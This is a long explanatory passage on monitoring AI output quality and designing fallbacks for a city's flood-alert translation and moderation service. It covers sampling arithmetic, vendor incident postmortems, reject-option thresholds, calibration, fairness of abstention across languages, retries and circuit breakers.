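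These results are less dramatic than they look, and they come from one run of one model in one pipeline. Even with clean evidence, about half the outputs failed the format test, which left plenty of room for improvement and makes the pipeline a poor stand-in for one that works. Rahman cautions against concluding that damaged evidence makes output tidier, and offers only guesses at the reason for the improvement, such as shorter evidence leaving less to express. The study also measured success from the model's own answers, with no human judge. It may have counted a stage as failing when the stage correctly reported that its evidence was inadequate, so some of the zeros may reflect good behavior. The audit caught every damaged case, but the study doesn't show how often it would object to clean ones.

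It does support counting badly formatted outputs separately from wrong ones, and it shows that detecting an error is not enough if the system lacks the information to fix it. In the flood service, a translation step that has only the summary can detect a missing deadline, but the software can restore it only if it has kept the officer's bulletin.

### Test items and human samples

Checks on single outputs are not enough to find a slow decline in quality, so the city could also run test items with known answers. It could pick 50 old bulletins, have a translator approve a translation of each, and run the bulletins through the live pipeline every morning without sending the results to phones. A good translation can be worded in many ways, so matching the approved text word for word would raise a false alarm almost daily. The test should instead look for facts that must survive translation, such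 as the hour and the instruction not to drive. The daily run would also expose an expired access key before the next flood.

Test items reveal only faults that affect similar inputs. Fifty bulletins about the river won't show how the model handles a chemical spill, and a bulletin of ordinary length won't trigger a fault that affects only long ones. The test items also become less useful if an engineer tunes the prompt until all 50 pass.

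People have to read some of the real output as well, and the amount of reading follows from simple arithmetic. If a share *p* of items is bad, the probability that *n* randomly chosen items are all good is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad item, that product has to fall to 0.05, which gives

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*), or roughly 3 / *p*.

If 1% of items are bad, a reviewer must check 299 randomly chosen items to have a 95% chance of finding at least one bad item. If 0.1% are bad, they must check 2,995. These figures assume that the reviewer recognizes every bad item. At the 1% rate, a reviewer who notices only four in five needs to check about 375 items instead of 300. Finding no bad items in a random sample of 300 is decent evidence that the error rate is below 1%, but little evidence that it is below 0.1%.

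The flood service sends three bulletins a month in two languages besides English, which makes six translations. At that rate, collecting 300 translations would take more than four years, and collecting 3,000 would take more than forty. So a bilingual reader should check every real alert, ideally within minutes of its release, and the city should use old or invented bulletins to reach those totals. At two minutes each, checking 300 bulletins takes ten hours per language. Checking 3,000 takes a hundred hours, which the city might pay for once, before launch, but not every month.

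Finding one bad item does not show that quality has changed. Suppose serious errors rise from one in 200 items to one in 40. A sample of 119 items has a 95% chance of including at least one error at the worse rate, but it also has a 45% chance at the better rate. To tell the two rates apart, the city could check 400 items and raise an alarm if it finds six or more errors. This would give a false alarm in about one in 60 samples and detect the decline more than nine times in ten, but it takes a much larger sample than the rule of 300 suggests.

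Even a small sample can reveal a problem when errors are common. In 2023, after someone pointed out errors in one article, the technology site CNET audited all 77 stories it had written with an AI tool and corrected 41, though Tobitt notes that only a small number needed substantial changes. A random sample of five stories would have had a 98% chance of including at least one that needed correcting. CNET's editors had already edited every story before publication, so reviewers have to check the sampled stories carefully against the facts.

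Reviewing items that a check has flagged helps a team find errors, but only a random sample can estimate how common errors are. For the reply filter, the city needs separate random samples of published and hidden replies. A moderator who reviews only hidden replies will never see the bus scam that the filter published.

### Alarms on the overall pattern

Software can also monitor aggregate measures, such as the share of requests the model refuses, the average length ratio, or the share of replies the filter hides, and raise an alarm when one moves outside its usual range. This doesn't require knowing the right answer for any item, so it is practical to run on all traffic.

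Suppose the reply filter normally hides 10% of 400 replies a day. The daily count will vary by chance around 40, with a standard deviation of 6, so the city sets an alarm for counts below 22 or above 58. If a new version of the filter hides only 5%, the alarm will sound on about two days in three. If the share falls only to 7%, the alarm will sound on about one day in ten, and an engineer may well dismiss it as noise.

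A tighter range detects smaller shifts but raises more false alarms. With 20 independent measures and limits at three standard deviations, a false alarm comes every two or three weeks. At two standard deviations, one comes nearly every day, and the staff will soon learn to ignore it. False alarms are harder to handle when they reflect real changes in the world. On the night of a flood, residents write different things, scammers appear, and the filter should hide more replies than usual, so the alarm goes off when the staff have the least time to look at it. Comparing the night with earlier floods would help, but the city has had too few of them. Alarms on totals also miss faults that affect a small share of items, or that make some outputs too long and others too short without changing the average.

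### Two episodes of quality faults at Anthropic

Large vendors run most of these checks and still miss failures. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, gives a detailed account of faults that had made its Claude models' answers worse without making requests fail.

The longest began on August 5, when the system started sending some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. At first this affected 0.8% of the model's requests. On August 29 a routine load-balancing change sent more requests to the wrong servers, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in that period had at least one message misrouted. Anthropic deployed a fix on September 4, after 30 days, and finished installing it on its own platforms and Google's on September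 16.

The other two faults were shorter, and Anthropic does not report what share of requests they affected. From August 25, a misconfiguration occasionally made models choose very unlikely tokens, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions. It affected two Opus models until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2. At about the same time, new code for choosing tokens exposed a hidden fault in a compiler, the program that translates code for the company's chips. This fault sometimes dropped the most probable next token. Anthropic reversed the change for Claude Haiku 3.5 on September 4 and for Opus 3 on September 12.

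The company ran evaluations, spot checks and trial releases to small groups, and it gives several reasons why these missed the faults. The evaluations were noisy, and Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a damaged answer could still get a good score. The symptoms differed between platforms, which made the complaints look random. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations where the faults had occurred. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody connected them with that day's load change.

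The failure was hard to detect in its early stage. When 0.8% of requests were going to the wrong server, a batch of 300 independent test requests would have had a 91% chance of including at least one of them. But if only one in ten of those misrouted requests produced a visibly worse answer, the chance of seeing a bad answer falls to about 21%. The requests also weren't independent. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, its follow-ups were likely to go there too, so some users had a bad week while most noticed nothing. Test items sent as one long conversation would have given little more information than a single request.

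Anthropic wrote on its status page that "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests were affected, as quoted on September 9 by Willison (2025) in *Anthropic status*. That description was fair for most of August. The company added that the impact had increased from August 29, but readers could hardly have inferred a share as high as 16%. It has since added a test for unexpected characters, similar to the language check, and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the live system.

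Anthropic had a comparable episode the following spring. Nolan's *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (2026) reported on April 14, 2026, that users had been saying for weeks that Claude had become worse. Nine days later, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the product around the model. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) points out that each change affected different users on a different schedule, which again made the reports hard to interpret.

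On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code to make it faster, then reversed the change on April 7 after users objected. On March 26, it released a change that cleared old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug made the clearing repeat at every later turn, so the model kept losing track of why it was doing things. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10. On April 16, it added an instruction to keep answers short, which it withdrew four days later.

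The idle-session bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and daily use by the company's own staff. Anthropic explains that the bug arose only in idle sessions and that two unrelated experiments hid it from employees. The instruction to be brief went through weeks of internal testing without a drop in any score. When the company later ran a broader set of evaluations, one showed a 3% drop, which is easy to overlook among many noisy results.

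Anthropic says that specific, reproducible examples from users let it find and fix the faults. Microsoft has also found that people catch many of the incidents that monitors miss. Anthropic also plans to have more of its staff use exactly the version that the public gets. The flood service can do the same for the price of a few phones. The control room should keep one phone subscribed to each language's list, and the bilingual reader should check the alert on that phone, where a fault in any earlier step will show.

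## Setting the confidence level below which output is withheld

An empty string or an English apology is plainly unfit to send to the Vietnamese list, but most doubtful outputs are less clear-cut. A checking model might estimate a 7% chance of a serious error in a translation, and the city has to decide beforehand whether that is too high. Vendors usually report confidence instead, so a 10% chance of error appears as a confidence of 90%, or 0.9.

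### The rule

Suppose an output has a probability *p* of being wrong. A wrong output does an amount of harm *W* and a correct one does none, so publishing does *p* × *W* of harm on average. Withholding does an amount *H* whether or not the output was any good, because readers have to wait or make do with a fallback. Withholding is better when *p* × *W* is greater than *H*, that is, when

*p* > *H* / *W*.

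Both thresholds come from the city's harm table. For the English alert, the officer's own two sentences have a harm score of 10 and a wrong alert scores 100, so the software should drop the model's summary when its chance of error is above 10%. For the Spanish alert, the automatic fallback is the English text, which scores 50, so the threshold is 50%. About 8% of the translations flagged by the automatic checks are bad, which is far below 50%, so the software should still send them.

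Asking the on-call translator does much less harm than replacing the translation. If the staff score a few minutes' delay at 5, a translation with more than a 5% chance of error should go to the translator first. The 50% threshold then applies only if the translator doesn't answer.

C. K. Chow published the rule in 1970, in work on pattern recognition, and researchers still call a machine's option of giving no answer the reject option. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) states the rule in general form, which is that a system should abstain when the expected loss from its best answer exceeds the loss from abstaining. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that applying the rule doesn't require the exact probability, only which side of the threshold the output falls on. If the threshold is a 10%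 chance of error, the system withholds an output with a 20% chance of error and one with a 60% chance alike.

Moderation needs two thresholds, because a filter can err by publishing a harmful reply or by hiding a harmless one. Let *q* be the chance that a reply is harmful, *A* the harm of publishing a harmful reply, *B* the harm of hiding a harmless one, and *H* the harm of holding a reply for human review. The expected harm is *q* × *A* for publishing and (1 − *q*) × *B* for hiding. Holding does the least expected harm when *q* lies between *H* / *A* and 1 − *H* / *B*. If the staff set *A*, *B* and *H* at 40, 10 and 2, the software should publish replies when *q* is below 5%, hide them when it is above 80%, and hold the rest. During a flood, a hidden reply might be a report of water in an underpass. If that raises *B* to 40, the filter should hide a reply without review only when *q* is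 above 95%.

### A thousand bulletins

Evacuation alerts are too rare to show the effects of a threshold. Suppose the city also translates 1,000 routine bulletins a year, about road works and permit deadlines, into Vietnamese. If it withholds a translation, readers see the English text with a note until a translator gets to it. The staff score this at 5 and a wrong translation at 50, so the threshold is a 10% chance of error.

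A checking model gives 800 translations a 2% chance of error, 150 an 8% chance and 50 a 40% chance. If those estimates are right, publishing everything produces 16 + 12 + 20 = 48 wrong translations, which cost 2,400 at 50 each. Under the rule, only the last group is withheld. That leaves 28 wrong translations, which cost 1,400, and adds 250 for the 50 withheld at 5 each, for a total of 1,650.

| Withheld | Coverage | Wrong among those published | Total harm | Total harm if the middle group's true rate is 16% |
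|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 4.8% | 2,400 | 3,000 |
| The riskiest 50 | 95% | 2.9% | 1,650 | 2,250 |
| The riskiest 200 | 80% | 2.0% | 1,800 | 1,800 |

A risk-coverage curve plots the error rate among published items against coverage, the share of items that the AI step handles itself. It shows how much accuracy the city gains with each extra item it withholds. Here, withholding the first 50 translations lowers the error rate by almost two percentage points, and withholding the next 150 lowers it by less than one.

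The curve helps a team that does not want to put a number on harm. The team can cap the error rate and publish as much as the cap allows, or fix the coverage and make the error rate as low as possible. Franc and colleagues proved that all of these approaches lead to the same procedure, which is to rank items by their chance of error and withhold those above a cutoff. Choosing the cutoff still implies a judgment about how harmful an error is compared with a withheld item. If the city insists on 2% and so withholds 200 translations, it is treating a wrong translation as at least 12.5 times as bad as a withheld one, because withholding a translation with an 8% chance of error is worthwhile only at that ratio or higher.

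The last column shows the effect of overconfidence. Suppose the checking model estimates that 8% of the middle group's translations are wrong, when 16% are. The city follows the estimates, withholds 50 translations, and suffers 2,250 of harm when it expected 1,650. Withholding the middle group as well, 200 translations in all, would have limited the harm to 1,800. The threshold was right, but the estimate put 150 translations on the wrong side of it. An equally large error in the estimate for the riskiest group, say 32% instead of 40%, would not have changed the decision.

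*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class of data. For the city, that would mean one threshold for Spanish and another for Vietnamese, if it has enough checked translations to set them.

### Where the estimates come from

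For translation, the confidence score usually comes from quality estimation, in which a model scores a translation by comparing it with the original, without a human translation for reference. *MTQE.en-he* (2026), a project on English-Hebrew translation, describes how a pipeline can then accept translations that score well and flag the rest for human review.

Garland and Berger (2026), in *ROC Analysis for Evaluating Translation Quality Estimation Systems*, measured how well such scores separate good translations from bad ones. They used the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen bad translation gets a worse score than a randomly chosen good one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. On data from a 2023 competition, the best estimator they tried for Chinese to English reached 0.81 on the output of a weak translation system but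 only 0.72 on the output of a strong one. For English to German, another estimator's AUC fell from 0.83 to 0.69 in the same comparison. Better translation systems make subtler errors, which are harder to detect.

A confidence score with an AUC of 0.72 helps modestly. Suppose 5% of translations are bad, and the scores of good and bad translations follow bell curves of the same width. A reviewer who reads the worst-scoring 10% of translations would then find about 30% of the bad ones, compared with 10% on average in a random sample of the same size. With an AUC of 0.81, the reviewer would find about 45%.

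In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) report on a later edition of the competition, with 16 language pairs. They measured how often a system agreed with a human rater about which of two translations of the same passage was better, counting ties. Across the 14 language pairs that had human translations for comparison, the best system that didn't use them scored 0.533, and the general-purpose model GPT-4.1 scored 0.489. A control system that reads only the translation scored 0.494, about as well as most of the other systems, even though it cannot detect that "leave by" has become "leave after".

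These figures probably understate how well the scores would work on short notices, since the organizers chose long and difficult texts. Ranking two versions of one text differs from ranking a year of different bulletins. But Lavie and colleagues also found that the scoring systems agreed poorly with people on languages with little training data and could give high scores to fluent text with the wrong meaning.

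As models make fewer mistakes, at least in languages with plenty of data, automatic scores can become a poorer guide to the errors that remain. *North Small Translate* (2026), a report from the AI company Cohere, found that one strong system had nearly solved the 2024 test set for such languages. On that set, differences in a popular automatic score reflected the metric's bias toward certain wording more than real errors. The 2026 test set was much harder for the same system.

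The choice of scoring model matters more for other languages. Gurav, Ranu and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Specific Quality Estimation for Machine Translation in Low-Resource Scenarios*, tested language models as judges of translations between English and Indian languages in health care, law, tourism and general text. The commercial models they tested did well with written instructions alone, but models with public weights were unreliable without further training, especially in the high-risk subjects. A city that runs its own small scoring model, to save money or to have one when the vendor is down, should expect to train it on examples.

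Summaries have no equivalent of the translation competition, and teams mostly rely on two methods. One is to have the model summarize the same text several times and check whether the versions agree. If nine of ten versions limit an evacuation order to people between the river and Mill Road and the tenth tells everyone to leave, the summary is unstable. But if the model drops the area every time, the versions will agree and this check will miss the error. The other method, comparing each claim in the summary with the source, can catch it.

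Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, tested two detectors based on repeated answers and one that uses signals from inside the model. They asked four models factual questions in five languages. On questions about capitals, the models answered 77% correctly in English and gave correct answers about 64% less often in Bengali. The detector based on internal signals lost about 6% of its AUC, and it outperformed the repeated-answer detectors in every language.

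That result is encouraging, but the detector has to learn from examples in the language concerned. When the researchers trained it only on English, its AUC on capitals in Urdu fell close to chance. A city that rents a model through a vendor also usually cannot see the model's internal signals. The tests used short questions with one right answer, so they provide little evidence about whether the detector would catch omissions in a summary.

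Evidence is mixed on whether summaries are less reliable in languages with little data. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, cites work in which summaries strayed further from the source in these languages when the model had to apply what it had learned in another language. It also cites a study of 30 languages that found no notable link between the amount of data and the rate of invented content. In one comparison, Swahili and Yoruba had the lowest rates, probably because the models often answered that they didn't know.

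Checking a summary against its source means asking whether one passage follows from another. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's gpt-6-luna on this question, using a service that returns a probability for each possible answer. They used 300 sentence pairs in each of 15 languages and accepted only answers with a probability of at least 0.9. In Urdu, 29% of the accepted answers were wrong. A threshold fitted on English to keep errors among accepted answers at 5% failed on new items in all 15 languages, including English.

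For moderation, the confidence estimate is normally the probability the classifier assigns to "harmful". This score is available for every reply without extra computation, but replies scored 0.9 may not be harmful nine times in ten.

### Calibration and guarantees

A score is calibrated if it matches the actual error rate. For example, about 8% of the translations that the checking model gives an 8% chance of error should be wrong. The usual summary measure, expected calibration error, sorts outputs into bands by score, finds the gap between the predicted and actual error rates in each band, and averages the gaps, weighted by band size. In the bulletin example, the middle group is off by eight points and makes up 15% of the total, so the calibration error is only 1.2 points. A vendor could present that as an excellent result, but the scores still led the city to the wrong decision.

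The remedy is to have people check a sample from each confidence band and replace the score with the error rate they find. A small sample can be misleading. Suppose the city checks 50 translations from the middle band and withholds the band if more than 10% of them are wrong. If the true error rate is 8%, the city will wrongly withhold the band about one time in five, and if the true rate is 16%, it will wrongly release the band about as often.

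Because errors are rare, it makes sense to check more of the risky items. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) sampled 3,000 of 46,479 machine translations of Pali texts, taking the 500 with the highest risk scores and 500 from each of five bands below them. A team that samples this way has to weight the results. If the city checked 50 bulletins from each of its three groups, with a 16% error rate in the middle group, about 19% of the sample would be wrong, although the rate for the whole year is 6%.

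Conformal methods use a checked sample to set a threshold that guarantees a limit on errors. Suppose the city has 299 translations that a person has marked right or wrong, and it wants no more than 2% of all translations to be both published and wrong. For each possible threshold, the software counts the wrong translations that would be published, adds one to allow for the next translation, whose outcome nobody knows yet, and divides by 300. It then picks the most lenient threshold for which the result is at most 2%, which here allows up to five errors in the sample.

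The guarantee holds on average. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026), which applies the method to translating English into formal logic, notes that a threshold using the whole error allowance can exceed that allowance in a particular case. The sample size also limits how strict the target can be. With 299 checked items, the strictest possible target is one in 300, and the flood service would again need years to collect that many real alerts.

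A related method gives a stronger guarantee, for instance 90% confidence that the chosen threshold meets the target, but it needs more labels. Yao and colleagues tested it with a 5% error target, using voice assistant requests in 51 languages and decision services from three vendors. With 150 checked items per language, it could certify a threshold in about 30% of trials on two of the services. With 300 items, it could do so in 63% of trials on one and 55% on the other. On the third service, it succeeded in only 18% of trials with 500 items. Thresholds fitted to the sample without a guarantee missed the target about half the time, as one should expect from picking the most lenient threshold that just passes.

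When a model's error rate is above the target, any statistical method must withhold some minimum share of its outputs. Suppose a share *m* of outputs is wrong, and the city wants at most a share *t* of what it publishes to be wrong. Even a perfect detector, which withheld only wrong outputs, would have to withhold at least (*m* − *t*) / (1 − *t*) of all outputs. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) credits this bound for conformal-type methods to Kotte. For the bulletins, with 4.8% wrong and a target of 2%, the minimum is about 3%, but the city has to withhold 20% because its scores are far from perfect. In a language where 16% of translations are wrong, the minimum is about 14%.

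All these guarantees assume that future items resemble the checked ones. During a flood they don't, because the officer writes in a hurry and mentions places that no earlier bulletin did. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) tunes its thresholds on held-out data in a similar way, but does not claim a conformal guarantee when the data shift. A vendor can also change the model. The name gpt-6-luna had no version number when Yao and colleagues tested it, so a customer could not tell from the name whether the model in December was the one its threshold had been fitted to in October. The city should refit its thresholds after any known change and rely on its daily test items to catch the others.

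### Who gets less when outputs are withheld

Withholding doubtful outputs lowers the average error rate, but it can leave some groups worse off. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, using five datasets, including 448,000 online comments labeled for toxicity. They divided each dataset into groups and raised the confidence threshold step by step. The comments, for example, were grouped by whether they were toxic and whether they mentioned Christianity. Average accuracy improved every time, but the group with the lowest accuracy gained much less, and sometimes its accuracy fell.

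In a test of whether one sentence follows from another, withholding output for half the items raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the second-worst. On photographs sorted by hair color, the worst group's accuracy fell as the model withheld more. For toxic comments, the results went up and down.

This happens when the model is confidently wrong about a group. Suppose the reply filter judges 100 Vietnamese replies and gets 30 wrong. If it is confident in 20 of the wrong decisions but only 30 of the 70 right ones, withholding the uncertain ones leaves 50 decisions, 20 of them wrong, and the error rate rises from 30% to 40%. Jones and colleagues found that training a model to be about equally accurate for every group before it withholds anything largely solved the problem, and withholding then helped every group. But the developers must know which group each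 training example belongs to, and a city that rents its filter has no say in the training.

Later work has mostly confirmed the warning. *FairlyUncertain* (2024), a benchmark, found that letting models abstain reduced overall errors but did not make outcomes more balanced between demographic groups. Methods that never abstained did best on five of the six fairness measures it reported. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) attributes the problem to uncertainty being concentrated in under-represented groups. Researchers have since designed methods that balance abstention across groups, but *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) argues that most evaluations look only at broad groups and so miss gaps in smaller ones.

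Yao and colleagues found a different inequality, in who gets an automatic answer at all. In their main experiment, each of the three services sorted 1,000 voice-assistant requests by purpose in each of 51 languages, and acted only if it gave its chosen purpose a probability of at least 0.9. When the request was for the time, gpt-6-luna chose the right purpose in English, Swahili and Javanese, but gave it probabilities of 0.98, 0.52 and 0.30 respectively, so only the English speaker would have got an answer without waiting for a person.

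Overall, gpt-6-luna handled 59% of requests in English, 36% in Swahili and 27% in Javanese. All 50 other languages had lower coverage than English on all three services. At most 8.2% of the accepted answers were wrong in any language, so a team that watched only its error rate would have missed the gap in coverage. The calibration error for gpt-6-luna didn't show the gap either. A team can find it by counting the requests that the model got right but passed to a person anyway. For gpt-6-luna, these made up 22% of all requests in English and 32% in Swahili.

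Setting a separate threshold for each language does not necessarily give all languages equal coverage. When Yao and colleagues fitted one per language to the same 5% error target, English still had 17 to 19 points more coverage than the average of the other languages. Translating every request into English first narrowed the gap more. At the 0.9 threshold, among requests that the model got right in both languages, translation cut English's lead from 8.6–11.7 points to 0.8–1.4 points. At the common error target, English kept a lead of 7 to 14 points. The experiment used requests to a voice assistant, and a toxicity filter might behave differently because insults and slang are harder to translate accurately than a question about the time.

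If the city translated Vietnamese replies into English before moderating them, a translation outage would also stop the filter from checking them. The city could reasonably do this in normal operation and hold Vietnamese replies when translation is down, as long as staff record how many replies they hold in each language. Yao and colleagues recommend reporting coverage by language at the threshold in use. Publishing these figures would also make it harder for an institution to use uncertainty as a pretext for passing over people it would rather not serve, a risk that *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) warns about.

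The rule *H* / *W* has an unequal effect even when every estimate is perfect. Suppose only three in ten people on the Vietnamese list can read the English alert or quickly find someone who can. By the same scoring as for Spanish, the English text would do 66 points of harm, so the threshold for replacing a Vietnamese translation would be 66%, against 50% for Spanish. The people with the worst fallback would get the least reliable translations. This is right given those two choices, since a doubtful alert in Vietnamese is still better than one most of them can't read. A stricter threshold alone would hurt them, but a better substitute would lower *H* and let the city be stricter without harming them.

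### How much people can review

A threshold is useful only if someone can handle the output it withholds. For example, a news site that translates 400 articles a day, with the same mix of risk as the city's bulletins, would send 80 a day to its editors if it withheld the riskiest 20%. Two editors who each work six hours a day and spend 15 minutes on each article can check 48. After five days, 160 articles are waiting, which is more than three days' work. An article that appears three days late has lost most of its value as news, so the cost of withholding it is higher than the 5 used to justify the threshold.

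The site could instead start from the 48, using a method Garland and Berger describe. The team takes a sample of translations that people have already checked, sorts it from worst score to best, marks the point where reviewers would run out of time, and counts the errors after it. In Garland and Berger's small illustration, six of ten segments contain errors. Reviewing the three with the worst scores leaves four errors, and reviewing the worst eight leaves one. The site can also use the list to work out how many reviewers it needs to reach a given error rate.

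Sorting by the chance of error alone wastes some of the reviewers' time. If a wrong evacuation notice scores 100 and wrong library hours score 5, reviewers should check a notice with a 6% chance of error before library hours with a 40% chance, because the expected harm is 6 rather than 2. The site should also decide what happens to articles that are above the threshold but rank too low for reviewers to reach. Publishing them with a warning or showing the original is better than leaving them in the queue.

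Garland and Berger assume that reviewers fix every error they see. If a reviewer catches only a share *r* of errors, checking is worthwhile only when *p* is above *H* / (*r* × *W*). For the routine bulletins, a translator who catches four errors in five raises the threshold from 10% to 12.5%. A longer queue raises it further, because tired reviewers catch fewer errors. The review time available also differs by language. A city with five Spanish translators and one Vietnamese translator will run out of Vietnamese review time first, even if it uses the same threshold for both.

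A flood alert with a low estimated chance of error should go out at once, with the bilingual reader checking it afterward and the duty officer ready to send a correction. At three bulletins a month, a translator could easily approve each one before it goes out. But if one translation in 200 has a serious error, holding every alert prevents half a point of harm on average and causes 5 points through delay.

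## Choosing and ordering the substitutes

If a city's only substitute for a Vietnamese translation is the English alert, it has to tolerate very doubtful translations, because the English text would do 66 points of harm. A better substitute would do less harm, and the city has seven kinds to choose from.

| Substitute | What it gives up | In the flood service |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | Time, and it adds load to a service that may be overloaded | Ask the same model again after a second |
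| Another model | Known quality, because the thresholds and test results belong to the usual model | Ask a second vendor, or run a small model on the city's own server |
| Stored earlier output | Freshness | Last month's Vietnamese page on how to sandbag a door |
| Rule or template | Detail, and anything its writer did not foresee | An approved Vietnamese sentence with gaps for the hour and the streets |
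| Person | Speed | The on-call translator |
| Unprocessed original | Readers who cannot use it | The English alert under a line in Vietnamese |
| Nothing, with a notice | The content itself | "Replies will appear after a person has read them" |

How much is lost by falling back to a template depends on how much of the model's work was necessary. *Less Is More* (Oliveira, 2026) describes five days of work on Palabrita, an Android word-guessing game that runs a small language model on the phone. In the original design, the model produced the whole puzzle, including the word, its category, its difficulty and five hints. It produced words with the wrong number of letters and kept breaking the required format. By the fifth day, the words came from a curated list and the model wrote only three short hints, with a fixed fallback in case it failed.

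This is one developer's account of one game, and models small enough for a phone make mistakes that larger ones rarely make. Still, a similar division of work would suit the flood service. A translator can approve the evacuation sentence in Vietnamese once, and ordinary code can fill in the hour and the streets from a form the officer completes. The model then translates only the rest of the bulletin, and if it fails, the order to leave still goes out in Vietnamese. The template doesn't cover a chemical spill or a street missing from the city's list, so the city needs another fallback for those cases.

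### Timeouts, retries and circuit breakers

The software needs a timeout, a limit on how long it waits for a step to answer before it does something else. Amazon's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* recommends first choosing what share of healthy requests it is acceptable to cut off by mistake, such as 0.1%, and then setting the timeout to the time within which the other 99.9% normally finish. If the timeout is too low, a small slowdown can become an outage, because nearly every request times out and the software sends it again. One Amazon system had a timeout of about 20 milliseconds, and some requests timed out after every new release because the timer also covered opening a secure connection. The engineers fixed this by opening the connections before new servers received traffic.

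Three bulletins a month are far too few to estimate a 99.9% limit. The 50 test bulletins that the city runs each morning, in two languages, give about 3,000 timings a month, and the limit would cut off the slowest three. Those timings all come from the same hour of the day, so the city should add some slack. Suppose it settles on 30 seconds. A careful retry then goes like this:

1. The software sends the request and waits up to 30 seconds.
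2. If the request times out or the vendor reports a fault on its own side, the software waits about a second and tries again. If the error means that the request itself is bad, as with an expired key, it goes straight to the next substitute, because the same request would fail again.
3. After another failure it waits about two seconds. Engineers call this doubling exponential backoff, and they add a random amount to each wait, called jitter, so that thousands of customers who failed together do not all come back together.
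4. After the third failure, about a minute and a half from the start, it gives up.

The limit on attempts matters most when the vendor is overloaded. AWS's *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls*, guidance from Amazon's cloud division, warns that unlimited retries can build up a backlog that produces a metastable failure, in which a system stays overloaded after the original fault has gone. Retries also multiply when several layers of software each make their own. In Amazon's example, five layers that each try three times put 243 times the normal load on the database at the bottom. In the flood service, the vendor's software library, the city's translation function and the job scheduler might each try three times. The resulting 27 calls would take more than 13 minutes at 30 seconds each, so only one layer should retry.

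Amazon also limits retries across all requests with a token bucket. Each retry uses a token, and once the bucket is empty, the software can retry only at a slow, fixed rate. AWS's *Retry behavior* lists such a quota among the default settings of its customers' software libraries.

Unlike translation, some actions are unsafe to repeat. If the city's software asks the phone network to send an alert and gets no reply within 30 seconds, the alert may have gone out anyway, and a retry could send it twice. The usual remedy is to give each alert a unique number and have the sending service ignore any number it has already handled.

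A model may answer the same question differently the second time, so a retry can also replace a bad answer. Oliveira's game retried for this reason, telling the model what had been wrong with its last attempt. But each retry also gives a bad answer another chance to get past the checks. Suppose the officer words a bulletin so oddly that the model gets it wrong nine times in ten, and the checks catch 90% of the errors. A wrong alert then goes out 9% of the time with one attempt and 22% of the time with up to three. If the checks reject a translation twice, the software should switch to something other than that model.

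A circuit breaker stops calls to a service that keeps failing. When recent failures pass a set limit, the breaker opens, and further calls fail at once without reaching the service. After a pause, the breaker typically lets a trial call through and closes if that call succeeds. Brooker, in *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?*, names two possible benefits. The caller does not waste time and memory on calls that are bound to fail, and a website can drop an optional feature and keep the rest.

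Brooker, who works on databases at Amazon's cloud division, doubts that breakers deliver this, because usually only part of a large service fails. He imagines a database that stores customers' records in three groups by initial letter, where the group from A to H is overloaded. If the breaker opens, customers in the other two groups lose a service that was working for them, and if it stays closed, it does nothing for customers in the overloaded group.

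AI vendors can also fail partially, as in the single-endpoint incidents at Microsoft. If a vendor's content filter begins rejecting Vietnamese requests, a breaker that counts all the city's calls to that vendor would cut off Spanish as well. The city could use one breaker per model and language, but at three bulletins a month, each would have too few calls to be useful. A breaker makes more sense for replies on a busy page. At 50 replies a minute with a 30-second timeout, about 25 replies are always waiting on calls that will time out during an outage, and an open breaker sends each one straight to the next substitute. Even there, Amazon prefers the token bucket, because a breaker puts the whole system into a different mode that is hard to test and can slow recovery.

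### Amazon's case against fallbacks

The same dislike of special modes has led Amazon to a more radical position, which is to almost never use fallbacks. Jacob Gabrielson, a senior engineer, explains why in the company's library of engineering advice, though he grants that fallbacks are sometimes unavoidable. When an airport's display boards go out, somebody has to write the flights on whiteboards, even though whiteboards are hard to read and keep current, and people make copying mistakes.

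Gabrielson argues that a software fallback is hard to test because the tester has to reproduce the conditions that trigger it. The fallback can also fail, since it may sit unused for months or years and its bugs then appear only during a crisis, when the engineers who wrote it have forgotten how it works. It can also spread the damage, as happened at Amazon around 2001.

Amazon's shop had started to show current shipping speeds for every product on a page. The data came from a supply chain database that could not keep up, since some pages listed 25 or more products. The team gave each web server a cache, a program that keeps copies of recent answers. If a server's cache failed, that server would query the database directly. This worked for several months, until all the caches failed at around the same time. Every web server then queried the database at once, and the load locked it up. The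 web servers were stuck waiting for answers, so no page of the shop loaded. The warehouses depended on the same database, and they stopped worldwide until Amazon fixed the problem. Without the fallback, the shop would have loaded without shipping speeds.

A test that broke one cache would not have revealed the danger, because the database could easily answer one server. Gabrielson also thinks the plan made no sense from the start, because the team had built the cache to avoid overloading the database, and the fallback overloaded it. He asks of fallbacks in general why, if the substitute is good enough, it isn't used all the time, and why, if it is worse, it is acceptable when something is already going wrong.

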